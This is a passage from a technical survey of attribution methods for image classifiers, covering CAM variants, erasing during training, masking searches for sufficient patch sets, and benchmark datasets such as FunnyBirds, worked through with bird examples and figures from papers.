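Zhou and colleagues attributed part of the problem to pooling, the step that reduces a grid to one number. With maximum pooling, only the strongest cell affects the score. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) explains that the correction signal during training therefore reaches only that cell, so the network learns from the most discriminative part of the object. With average pooling, every cell receives the signal, and a weak response on the wing lowers the score. However, the map may then spread into background that often accompanies the object.

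Zhou and colleagues tested this by training the GoogLeNet network with average pooling and with maximum pooling. Classification error was about the same, at 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with maximum pooling. Localisation error was slightly lower with average pooling, at 56.4% compared with 57.8%. Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, found a larger localisation gap with AlexNet. When they supplied the correct class, the network located 54.9% of objects with average pooling and 50.4% with maximum pooling.

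Here the pooling changes what the network learns, but pooling can also affect the map alone. Grad-CAM averages gradients to weight the feature maps of a trained network. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maximum gradient instead, localisation got worse even though the classifier was the same.

Even with average pooling, training can still favour one part, because the classification loss fades once the network classifies the image correctly. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the training signal is proportional to $1 - P_c$, where $P_c$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. At the start, the score is 0 and the signal is 0.5. At a score of 5, the probability is 99.3% and the signal is about 0.007, roughly 75 times weaker. If the head alone brings the score to 5, training does little to make the network use the wing as well.

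An invented example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose the score is $a h + b w$, where $h$ and $w$ are the part scores for the head and wing, and the weights $a$ and $b$ start at zero. Every goldfinch in the training set has $h = 1$ and $w = 0.3$, and every bird of the other class has $h = -1$ and $w = -0.3$, so either part alone separates the classes perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its part score, so $b$ is always $0.3a$. When the score for a goldfinch reaches 5, $a$ is 4.59 and $b$ is 1.38, and the wing contributes only 0.41 of the score, or 8%. Covering the head lowers the predicted probability of goldfinch from 99.3% to 60%.

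If the head had been missing from every training image, gradient descent would have raised $b$ to 16.7 to reach the same score, though more slowly. The wing's weight stays low because learning the head leaves little training signal for the wing. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A related idea, simplicity bias, is that networks tend to learn features that are easy to compute even when more complicated ones predict the class equally well. For example, a patch of red on a goldfinch's face may be easier to learn than the arrangement of bars on its wing.

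Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, argue that the network's final activation, a sigmoid or softmax, causes the problem by letting through only some of the information relevant to the task. They propose training without it. In the example above, this effect is hard to distinguish from that of the fading loss, because the sigmoid also flattens once the score is high.

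All of these accounts concern the model, except for the choice of pooling inside Grad-CAM. If they are right, a head-only map may accurately reflect a classifier that has learned little about wings. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) offers an explanation that concerns only the map. Most CAM methods use the last convolutional layer, whose grid is too coarse to follow an object's outline. That layer may therefore lose detail that earlier layers still contain.

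### Hiding parts during training

If a network learns little about a bird's wing because the head is enough to classify the bird, hiding the head should force it to learn the wing. Singh and Lee hid random squares of each training image. They divided the image, which was 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid, for example 16 squares of 56 by 56, and hid each square with a probability of one half, choosing again every time the network saw the image. They filled the hidden squares with the dataset's average colour so that the first layer's typical response would be about the same as for the complete images used at test time.

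Hiding squares of the training images raised AlexNet's localisation accuracy from 54.9% to 58.7% and GoogLeNet's from 58.4% to 60.3% when the correct class was supplied. Classification accuracy fell by a point or two. Hiding also reversed the ranking of maximum and average pooling. With 56-pixel squares, maximum pooling rose from 50.4% to 59.3% and average pooling from 54.9% to 58.4%. This fits the training-signal account, because a network with maximum pooling can learn about the wing in the rounds when the head is hidden.

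Dropping individual pixels instead of whole squares lowered AlexNet's localisation accuracy to 42.2%, or to 53.5% when Singh and Lee also dropped pixels at test time. A head with half of its pixels missing is still recognisable, so training this way does little to make the network use other parts.

In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) used the classifier's own map to choose what to hide. They trained a network, computed its class activation map for each training image, painted over the highest-scoring region with the average colour, and trained again. In their example, the first map highlights a dog's head, and after the head is erased, the next map highlights its body. They then merged the erased regions and used them as labels to train a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel.

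They tested the result on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of objects. Mean IoU, averaged over those classes and the background, was 44.9% with the regions from one round, 49.5% with two, 50.9% with three and 48.8% with four. For birds the figures were 45.9%, 60.9%, 64.1% and 59.7%. The classifier's final training loss rose from about 0.05 in the first round to 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15 in the next three. By the fourth round little of the object was left in some pictures, and the network had to rely on the surroundings.

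Some of that gain came from finding more objects rather than more parts of the same object. In one picture of three cows, the first map covered the cow on the right, and the other two showed up only after that cow was erased.

Zhang and colleagues built the erasing into one network, called ACoL, in which two classifiers share the same early layers. The network sets the features passed to the second classifier to zero wherever the first classifier's map exceeds a threshold. The final map takes the larger of the two classifiers' values at each point. On ImageNet, localisation error for the VGG network fell from 57.2% to 54.2%. Adding a third classifier did not improve results significantly, so two classifiers may already find most of what helps reduce this error.

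All three methods trained or retrained networks with parts missing. Singh and Lee trained theirs from scratch, Wei and colleagues retrained after each erasure, and Zhang and colleagues trained the second classifier on erased features from the start. The results are good evidence that bodies and wings can identify a class, but they do not establish that the original classifier used those parts. In the goldfinch example, retraining without the head raises the wing's weight from 1.38 to 16.7, so a map of the retrained network would strongly highlight a wing that the first network barely used.

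Singh and Lee's comment on earlier work suggests the same. They say that hiding patches only at test time had no significant effect on localisation because the network had already learned to focus on the most discriminative parts. However, they were interpreting someone else's method and ran no experiment to test this explanation. Testing the original network requires covering parts without retraining, as searches for minimal sufficient sets do.

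### The gains under controlled conditions

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, doubted that the gains were real. Every method after CAM had added settings, such as how much to erase, and researchers often chose these using hand-drawn boxes, sometimes from the test set. ACoL's localisation error on ImageNet, for example, was 62.6% with an erasing threshold of 0.5, worse than the CAM baseline, but 54.2% with a threshold of 0.6.

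Choe and colleagues tuned each method on the same small set of images with boxes or outlines, trying 30 random combinations of settings, and used the best cut-off for each method's maps instead of a fixed 20%. They ran CAM and five later methods on three kinds of network and three datasets. ImageNet and the bird dataset CUB have boxes, while OpenImages has exact outlines, so scores on OpenImages measure how well the map separates object pixels from background.

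| Method | ImageNet | CUB birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Network trained on the tuning images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Averaged over all results, Hide-and-Seek beat CAM by 0.2 points, and no method gained more. ACoL scored 0.9 points below CAM. Individual results varied much more. On birds, for instance, Hide-and-Seek gained about five points with two of the networks and lost 4.4 with the third. Milder erasing generally worked better than heavy erasing. The last row shows that simply training on the few labelled images beat every method that used them only for tuning.

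For this comparison, Choe and colleagues evaluated each network at the stage of training where it localised best on the tuning images, but they later decided that many of the early peaks in performance were noise. They now recommend using the final stage.

CAM can seem to miss part of an object partly because of the cut-off used to draw the box. On a picture of a duck, CAM has a sharp peak on the face, while Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread their scores over the body. The spread-out maps give a better box at a fixed cut-off, but the boxes are about equally good when each method gets its best cut-off. The CAM already included the duck's body, with scores lower than the face's but high enough to stand out from the background. The scores on OpenImages support this reading, since they cover all cut-offs and don't depend on boxes.

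However, a good cut-off is hard to choose without bounding boxes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that localisation drops significantly when researchers choose the network using class labels alone and the cut-off from the image itself. Someone looking at a single heatmap is in much the same position, with no box to show where the bird ends.

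Choe and colleagues also raise a deeper problem with the example of ducks, which usually appear on water with their feet out of sight. If water predicts "duck" better than feet do, then a map that ranks regions by how strongly they indicate the class must put water above feet, and no cut-off can include the feet and exclude the water. The map would show the evidence correctly but fail to pick out the duck, so localisation scores can't establish whether a map is faithful. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, make the same point about every measure that compares a heatmap with an object's outline, because all such measures rely on the assumption that the classifier bases its decision on the object.

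The re-evaluation also left out methods based on input gradients, which researchers rarely use for localisation. Its results apply to CAM and may not hold for Integrated Gradients.

### Several objects of the same class

A picture of three swans raises the same problem as a bird with several parts. In an example from Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, Grad-CAM mainly highlights the two most visible swans, while a variant, Grad-CAM++, also highlights the third, which is only partly in view. Both maps come from the same network, so the difference is due entirely to the method. The researchers suggest that the classifier might still recognise the picture from the partly visible swan if the other two were gone. If so, each swan would be sufficient on its own.

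Chattopadhay and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, changed how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. Suppose one feature map responds to a large swan in 40 cells and another responds to a partial swan in 5, with activations and gradients of 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages each gradient over the whole grid, so the large swan gets eight times the weight. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead. In the form given by *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023), the factor for each cell is

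$$c^k_{uv} = \frac{\partial^2 Y/(\partial A^k_{uv})^2}{2\,\partial^2 Y/(\partial A^k_{uv})^2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\partial^3 Y/(\partial A^k_{uv})^3}$$

where $Y$ is the class score. In a network built from ReLUs, the second and third derivatives of the raw score are zero almost everywhere, which makes this 0/0. The standard way out is to use $Y = \exp S_c$. With $g$ for the gradient of $S_c$, the factor then simplifies to $1/(2 + g\sum A)$. In the swan example it is 1/42 for the large swan and 1/7 for the partial one, so the weights are 40/42 and 5/7, or 0.95 and 0.71. The partial swan is no longer faint.

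But that depends on unrealistically large numbers. The product $g\sum A$ is here the feature map's own contribution to the class score. If a score of 10 comes from 500 feature maps, the average contribution is 0.02 and the factor is 0.495. The factor is then nearly the same for every feature map, so the correction disappears and the method reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

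*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) describes the two methods as very approximately equivalent and criticises the Grad-CAM++ formula as numerically unstable and not properly justified. In a test that fits this criticism, Chattopadhay and colleagues let negative gradients back into Grad-CAM++, and it did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM++ may well bring out an extra swan, but probably not because of its elaborate weights.

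The same weakness is more serious in medical images, where a doctor who trusted the heatmap could overlook a second lesion. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM matched the outlines best of the seven, but a separate group of radiologists matched them better. The gap was widest for pathologies that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. The cause of the gap is less clear, because a classifier can report a disease from a single lesion, and a map that shows only one may accurately reflect what the classifier used.

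### The whole bird or the telling detail

Two methods from 2025 are based on opposite criticisms of CAM. Cai and Abhayaratne say that it covers too little of the object, while Zhang, Gu and colleagues say in *Finer-CAM* that it covers too much.

Region-CAM, Cai and Abhayaratne's method, adds up positive gradients from several layers, including early ones with a finer grid. It then groups pixels with similar features and gives every pixel in a group the group's average score. On the PASCAL VOC training images, this raised mean IoU from 46.5% to 60.1% with no change to the classifier. That is a large improvement for outlining objects, but the resulting map is riskier to use as an explanation. If part of the wing falls into the same group as the head, it receives a high score because its features are similar, whether or not the classifier's decision depends on it.

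Finer-CAM is for classifiers that tell similar species apart. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, for example, both have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On one photograph of a grosbeak, the ordinary maps for the two classes are almost identical, and both emphasise the body. Finer-CAM instead explains the difference between the scores, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $c$ is the target species, $d$ is the similar species and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison.

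Suppose the body adds 5 to the score of both species and the wing adds 2 to the grosbeak's score only. With $\gamma = 0$, which is ordinary Grad-CAM, 71% of the map's mass falls on the body. At the default of 0.6, the body keeps $5 - 3 = 2$ units, so the mass is split equally between the two parts. At $\gamma = 1$, all of it is on the wing. The photograph and the classifier are the same in all three cases.

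The Finer-CAM team tested the method by hiding the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measuring how much further the network's confidence fell for the true species than for the most similar one. On a set of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The improvement is unsurprising, because the team designed the measure around the same contrast that the method is built to find. On a standard test that tracks only the true species, where lower is better, the two were nearly level, at 0.079 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Finer-CAM.

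Whether attribution maps come out too narrow or too broad may depend on how the classifier was trained. Choe and colleagues suspected that networks trained only on birds focus on a few parts because features that all birds share don't help tell them apart. The Finer-CAM team instead took image features from CLIP, a model trained on general pictures and captions, and trained only a final linear layer on the birds. CLIP's broader training would favour features that represent a whole blue body, which could explain why the maps were broad, but these studies did not compare the two kinds of training directly.

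## Masking searches: how many sets of parts are enough

A masking search tests a trained classifier without changing what it has learned, unlike hiding parts of an object during training. A researcher hides some patches of a photograph, runs the network on the rest, records its confidence in the original class (the probability $P_c$), and repeats this for many combinations of patches.

The goal is usually to find a minimal sufficient set, a set of patches that keeps the classifier confident when everything else is hidden, but no longer does if any one patch is removed. Two such sets with no patch in common would be like the head and wing under $\max(h, w)$, where either part was enough.

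### Searching a grid of patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for these sets in ImageNet photographs, using the VGG network. They divided each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7, or 49 patches, and set the pixels of hidden patches to zero. Write $f(N)$ for the confidence when only the patches in $N$ are visible and $f(x)$ for the confidence on the whole image. Then $N$ is a minimal sufficient set if

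$$f(N) \ge 0.9\, f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(N \setminus \{p\}) < 0.9\, f(x) \ \text{ for every patch } p \in N$$

For example, suppose the network is 80% confident that the whole photograph shows a goldfinch. It must be at least 72% confident when it sees only the patches in a set, and removing any one of those patches must lower its confidence below 72%.

There are about 8.2 billion ways to choose 10 patches out of 49, far too many to try. Shitole and colleagues therefore used beam search, which builds several candidate sets in parallel and drops the weaker ones at each step. An attribution map guides the search. In the widest version, each of the 15 highest-scoring patches starts a candidate set. The program extends every candidate in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-scoring patches it lacks, and runs the classifier on all 225 results. It keeps the 15 sets for which the classifier's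 confidence is highest and repeats the step until the sets meet the definition. Building sets of ten patches takes nine rounds, or about 2,000 runs of the network.

The search found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, a fifth of the image, for about 80% of the photographs. Sets of the same size chosen using attribution maps from Grad-CAM, or from I-GOS, which optimises a mask using gradients, were sufficient for only about half of the photographs.

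But the search depends on the kind of map it is meant to improve on. At each step, it adds only one of the 15 highest-ranked remaining patches, so a set of ten can contain only patches from the map's top 24. If the map ranks a bird's wing among the lowest 25 patches, the search cannot find a small set on the wing, even if one exists.

### About two sets per image, or about one

Shitole and colleagues then counted how many different sets each photograph had, once for sets with no patch in common and once for sets that could share at most one patch.

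| Shared patches allowed | Average number of sets | One set | Two sets | Three to five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 79% of images | 15% | 3% |
| One | 4.51 | 59% of images | 16% | 15% |

The paper gives averages of about two sets per image with no overlap and about five with one shared patch. These averages do not fit the percentages. With no overlap, the images with one to four sets contribute about 1.19 to the average. The remaining 3% would need more than 20 sets each to raise it to 1.87, but the search returns at most 15. The paper also gives two as the most common number of sets, although 79% of the images supposedly have exactly one.

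The percentages are probably the better guide. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account of the work by the Oregon State University group, reports that about 30% of images have more than one set when sets may share one patch, close to the percentages in the table. With no overlap, the share is roughly 20%. For most ImageNet photographs, then, the search found no separate alternative set that a concentrated map could have missed.

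Sufficient sets that share a patch are weaker evidence against concentrated maps than sets with no overlap. Suppose the sufficient sets for a bird are head and wing, head and tail, and head and foot. They count as three different sets because any two share only the head. But hiding the head leaves none of the three complete, so a map with most of its mass on the head would correctly highlight the one part the classifier cannot do without. Only sets with no overlap show that the classifier could do without the highlighted part.

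Patches also don't correspond to object parts. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch is 32 pixels wide, so two separate sets might cover two halves of a large head, or two different birds.

Other networks may give different counts. With ResNet-50, the averages were 1.73 and 3.41, though Shitole and colleagues suspect that the maps guiding the search caused the difference. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) compared convolutional networks with transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They distinguished models that combine parts from models that accept alternatives, so VGG's counts may not hold for transformers. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening also look for multiple explanations of a single image, starting from a causal definition of explanation.

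### Showing people more than one set

Shitole and colleagues present the sets as a structured attention graph. The top level contains up to three sufficient sets with as little overlap as possible. The levels below show each set with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each with the classifier's confidence. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%.

One of their graphs explains why VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". The network mistook a fence for a cart, and it also used the fence's reflection. Its confidence was over 83% with both visible and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection alone was not enough. A heatmap could highlight both, but it couldn't show that the reflection counts only together with the fence.

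To test whether the graphs help, Shitole and colleagues recruited 60 engineering students and gave each of them either a graph, a Grad-CAM map or an I-GOS map as an explanation. In each of ten questions, the students saw a photograph and two copies of it with different regions hidden, and chose which copy the classifier would be more likely to put in the original class. Guessing would get 5 right on average. Students with the graph averaged 8.6, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM.

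The heatmaps were therefore nearly useless for this task. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that students did slightly better with no explanation, at 57%, perhaps because a single map misled them into focusing on a single explanation. But the test favoured the graph, because it used images with several sufficient sets and asked about the classifier's confidence on partly hidden images, which the graph displays. Students also needed about 70% more time with the graph, and they scored only 66% with an earlier version that did not highlight the patches relevant to a question.

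### Keeping a prediction and destroying it

While developing I-GOS, the Oregon State group first suspected that images have several sufficient sets of parts. In some photographs, such as one of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing that patch from the full image barely lowered the confidence, so the rest of the bus was also enough.

Redundancy of this kind affects the standard tests of attribution maps, Insertion and Deletion. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define them as averages over all sizes of the top-k selection:

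$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(\text{top } k \text{ only}), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(\text{all but the top } k)$$

A good map should have a high Insertion score, because adding its top pixels restores the prediction quickly, and a low Deletion score, because removing them destroys the prediction quickly.

When there are several sufficient sets, these two goals can require different maps. Suppose an image has four patches, showing a bird's beak, eye, wing bar and wing tip. The classifier recognises the bird with full confidence if the beak and eye are both visible, or if the wing bar and wing tip are both visible. Otherwise its confidence is zero.

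| Order of patches | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, eye, wing bar, wing tip | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Beak, wing bar, eye, wing tip | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Insertion restores the prediction quickly if the map's top two patches are both on the head, because together they complete one set. Deletion destroys it quickly if one patch is on the head and the other on the wing, because removing them disrupts every set. Tuning a method for Insertion therefore favours concentrated maps, while tuning it for Deletion favours spread-out ones, even though the classifier is the same.

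I-GOS shows how a map can do well on one test and poorly on the other. It searches for regions whose removal lowers the model's confidence, and tends to find masks that break up important features without covering them completely. Its successor, iGOS++, also searches for regions that are sufficient on their own, which raised the Insertion score from 66% to 73% on the 7 by 7 grid.

### Scoring a region by what it adds

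A cheaper search builds up a single set, adding at each step the region that raises the score most. This is greedy selection. If $S$ is the set so far and $F$ is the score, a new region $r$ gets credit for its marginal gain:

$$\Delta(r \mid S) = F(S \cup \{r\}) - F(S)$$

A marginal gain measures the effect of adding a whole region to those already chosen, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the full image. The earlier example, where the head scores 1.0 and the wing 0.9, shows how much this difference matters.

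| Class score | Gradient (head, wing) | Marginal gain, head added first |
|---|---|---|
| $h + w$ | (1, 1) | 1.0, then 0.9 |
| $\max(h, w)$ | (1, 0) | 1.0, then 0 |
| $\min(h, w)$ | (0, 1) | 0, then 0.9 |
| $\min(1, h + w)$ | (0, 0) | 1.0, then 0 |

Under the capped sum, greedy selection finds the head, which the gradient misses, but then gives the wing no credit because adding it doesn't raise the score. When parts are redundant, greedy selection therefore concentrates credit on one of them by design. That is fine if the aim is to find one compact reason for the prediction, but a low rank for the wing does not mean that the classifier can't use it.

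Greedy selection can also be unstable where Integrated Gradients is stable. Under the capped sum, the earlier small change to the image, to $h = 0.94$ and $w = 0.96$, barely changed the Integrated Gradients scores. But greedy selection would pick the wing first, for a gain of 0.96, and the head would then add only 0.04, so nearly all the credit would move from the head to the wing.

*Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses greedy selection with a score that partly counteracts this. The score adds four terms: how certain the classifier is about the selected regions, how different the regions are from one another, how well their combined features match those of the target, and how much the image loses without them. The second term favors regions that look different, even if they add little to the prediction.

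How much that term helps depends on the images. When Chen and colleagues left it out, Insertion fell from 0.575 to 0.262 on photographs of celebrities' faces, but only from 0.726 to 0.723 on birds. They formed regions by ranking small patches with an existing attribution map and grouping patches of similar rank, so a region did not correspond to a bird part and could mix pieces of the head, the wing and the background.

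The 2024 paper claims that its score is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. If adding a region also never lowers the score, greedy selection is guaranteed at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size.

But parts that are jointly needed violate this condition. Suppose a bird's body alone gives a confidence of 0.4, each half of its head alone gives 0.1, and the two halves together give 0.9. The body with either half gives 0.5. A greedy search for two regions starts with the body and ends at 0.5, which is 56% of the 0.9 that the two halves of the head give. The second half adds 0.1 to an empty set but 0.8 to a set that contains the first half, so the returns increase.

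Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of diminishing returns in LIMA, a later version of the method presented in *Less is More*. They allow for regions that are redundant, regions that work only together and regions that lower the score. They also report that these interactions become more complex in larger models and when the prediction is wrong, which makes it harder for traditional attribution methods to explain the prediction accurately. LIMA still selects regions greedily, so it could make the same mistake with the two halves of the head.

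### The best four regions and the best six

The bird with the split head also shows why a ranking can be misleading. The best single region is the body, but the best pair doesn't include it. The top pixel in an attribution map is always one of the top two, so no single map can give the best set at every size.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in real photographs with a method called TRACE. TRACE divides an image into about 64 regions and searches directly for the best set of a fixed size. In each of five rounds, it tries 32 random sets, keeps the seven that give the classifier the highest confidence, and makes the regions in those seven more likely to appear in the next round.

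Gu and colleagues ran the search for sets of different sizes on 100 photographs with a CLIP transformer. They compared the four highest-ranked regions of the six-region set with the set the search chose when limited to four. The two shared only 43% of their regions, or fewer than two out of four. When the larger set had 16 regions, the overlap fell to 28%. Two random sets of four would share about 6%, so the choices were related but far from nested.

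The different sets led to similar results. When Gu and colleagues used them as the start of a full greedy ranking, Insertion was 0.868 for four regions, 0.872 for eight and 0.861 for 16. This is consistent with many images having several sets that are about equally good. But Insertion is not very sensitive to the starting set. A ranking that began with eight random regions still scored about 0.826, compared with 0.839 for plain greedy selection.

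Some of the mismatch may come from the search itself. There are 635,376 ways to choose four regions out of 64, and TRACE tries at most 160 of them, so it returns the best set it tried, which may not be the best overall. Two searches for the same number of regions might also disagree. Gu and colleagues did not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to the change in the number of regions.

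### What masked images can show

All of these searches assume that a classifier's response to a mostly hidden photograph shows how it handles the full one. This assumption is doubtful because the network was not trained on mostly hidden images. The Oregon State group compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes designed to make a network give wrong answers. A search that tries thousands of masks may find one that works because of a quirk in the network's response to unfamiliar images, a risk that grows as the patches get smaller. In their study of overinterpretation, Carter and co-authors found that networks make confident predictions from tiny subsets of pixels. Such a subset is sufficient by definition, but calling it a part of the bird would be misleading.

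The results also depend on what fills the hidden area. When Shitole and colleagues filled it with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph instead of black, more images had a sufficient set of a given size. They suspect that the edges of the black patches had been lowering the network's confidence. But a blurred copy may still contain useful evidence, such as a goldfinch's yellow colour, so they check that the network's confidence on the blurred image alone is close to zero.

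Despite these problems, masking can reveal real faults in a network. The group applied iGOS++ to a network meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the maps sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner. When the chest was blurred and only the characters were visible, the network still diagnosed some patients with the disease. Removing the characters from the data significantly improved such networks' performance on new images, which confirmed the fault without relying on masking. Images of a bird re-rendered without its wing could provide a similar check.

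Even if parts could be hidden in a perfectly natural way, finding several sufficient sets would not prove that the classifier works like a max, or that its gradient maps will concentrate on one part. Suppose that the head and the wing each add 5 to the raw score in a choice between two classes, and that their contributions are simply summed. The network's confidence is 99.3% with either part alone and 99.995% with both. Each part passes the 90% test on its own because the softmax levels off, so a search would find two separate sufficient sets. Yet neither part blocks the other, and gradient times input on the raw score would give them equal credit.

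Using the raw score instead of the confidence would solve this particular problem, but a researcher who only hides whole parts still could not distinguish $\max(h, w)$ from $\min(1, h + w)$. In the worked example, the two differ only when a part is partly present, so the researcher would have to weaken the parts without removing them. If the part scores fell by half, to 0.5 and 0.45, the max would be 0.5 and the capped sum 0.95.

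## Images with known part importance: do the maps miss parts?

With an ordinary photograph, we can't tell whether a map that highlights only the head is wrong, because nobody knows how much the wing contributed to the classifier's decision. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation of a real photograph "fundamentally ill-defined", since a model may rely on shortcuts that people would not think of. Covering the wing gives an estimate of its contribution, but the patch may also disturb the network. Several groups have therefore built artificial images, and one group has built an artificial network, to control what can affect the decision.

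### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoon birds rendered from 3D models. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail attached to a neutral body. The 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings allow 2,592 different birds, and the researchers picked 50 at random as the species. To remove a wing, they render the scene again without it, which leaves no grey patch. They also remove between zero and five parts from half of the training images, so the training set includes birds without wings. For a bird with missing parts, training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct.

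The importance of a part is the drop in the raw class score when that part is removed. The map's estimate of that importance is the total attribution inside the part's outline. The researchers compare the two rankings of the five parts using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In a separate deletion check, they remove every part that holds more than a set share of the attribution and count how often the predicted species changes.

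| Method | Rank correlation: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT | Deletion check passed: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 69% | 53% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 93% | 69% | 68% |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 70% | 74% | 70% |

ViT is a transformer, and RISE averages the network's responses to many random masks. Hesse and colleagues did not score the plain gradient.

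Gradient times input ranked the parts little better than chance. The other methods did better, but only slightly on ResNet-50. Small gaps mean little, because training a network a second time shifted the correlations for the two gradient methods by up to 0.06. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because the methods convey relative importance poorly, or because an attribution map is too simple a description of what the network does.

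The deletion check is the more useful of the two measures for finding missed alternatives. If the head and wing are each sufficient and a map highlights only the head, the prediction survives when the head is removed, so the map fails the check. Integrated Gradients failed for 8 to 15% of the birds, but some of those failures probably happened by chance and don't indicate a missed alternative. A bird left with only its tail still matches five or six species on average, so a network that picks among them at random would keep the original answer about 18% of the time.

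Gradient times input failed far more often, for 47% of the birds on ResNet-50. But the same maps flagged 46% of the bird parts and background objects whose removal hardly changed the score. That looks more like scattered attribution than attribution concentrated on one part.

FunnyBirds mixes several of the four situations. One part is almost never enough to identify a species, since 50 species share nine tails. A rough calculation from the number of variants suggests that the tail and wings together are unique for about 40% of species, and the beak, eyes and feet together for about 36%. For about one species in seven, either group would be enough, but every part in that group would be needed. These figures describe the data, and a trained network may use the parts differently.

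FunnyBirds is also a less demanding test of whether maps concentrate on one region, because its training procedure removes parts of the birds. This resembles the hiding methods used in object localisation, which push a network to learn parts beyond the head. An ordinary classifier, trained only on complete birds, might depend on fewer parts.

### What removing one part at a time leaves out

The rank correlation depends on removing each part from an otherwise complete bird. The resulting drops can be calculated from the earlier part scores, 1.0 for the head and 0.9 for the wing.

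| Situation | Class score | Drop without head | Drop without wing | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts add up | $h + w$ | 1.0 | 0.9 | (1.0, 0.9) |
| Each part is sufficient | $\max(h, w)$ | 0.1 | 0 | (1.0, 0) |
| The parts are jointly needed | $\min(h, w)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) |
| The model ignores the wing | $h$ | 1.0 | 0 | (1.0, 0) |

Removing parts one at a time works well when their contributions add up, and if both parts are needed, it reveals when a map has missed one. In the min row, Integrated Gradients assigns the head zero attribution, although removing the head lowers the score by 0.9.

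The method fails when either part is sufficient. If the head and the wing each scored 1.0 alone, removing either one would not lower the score, and the method would rate both as unimportant even though the score depends only on them. If the head alone scores 1.0 and the wing alone 0.9, removing the head lowers the score by 0.1 and removing the wing doesn't lower it. The method then ranks the head above the wing. Because only the order counts, a map with all its mass on the head gets the highest rating, and so does the Shapley division of 0.55 and 0.45.

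Another FunnyBirds measure even penalises the more complete map. It marks a map down for highlighting unimportant parts, and it counts a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%, which is true of the wing under max.

Hesse and colleagues state that the correlation assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually, and they accept that the real network may not work this way. They argue that it is not yet sensible to evaluate anything beyond individual parts, because most explanations give each feature its own importance. That is reasonable as a first step, but it means a good correlation can't rule out that a map missed an alternative.

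The rendered birds would allow a better test, based on each part's Shapley value. Removing a part from a complete bird measures only what it adds when the other four parts are present, whereas the Shapley value also counts what it adds when some or all of them are missing. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so 500 test birds would need 16,000 renderings. The network was trained on birds with any number of missing parts, so most of the usual objections to such images would not apply.

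### A digit and an empty block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a simpler dataset, BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block holds a square crossed by diagonals, which is the same for both classes. The signal block is on top in half of the images.

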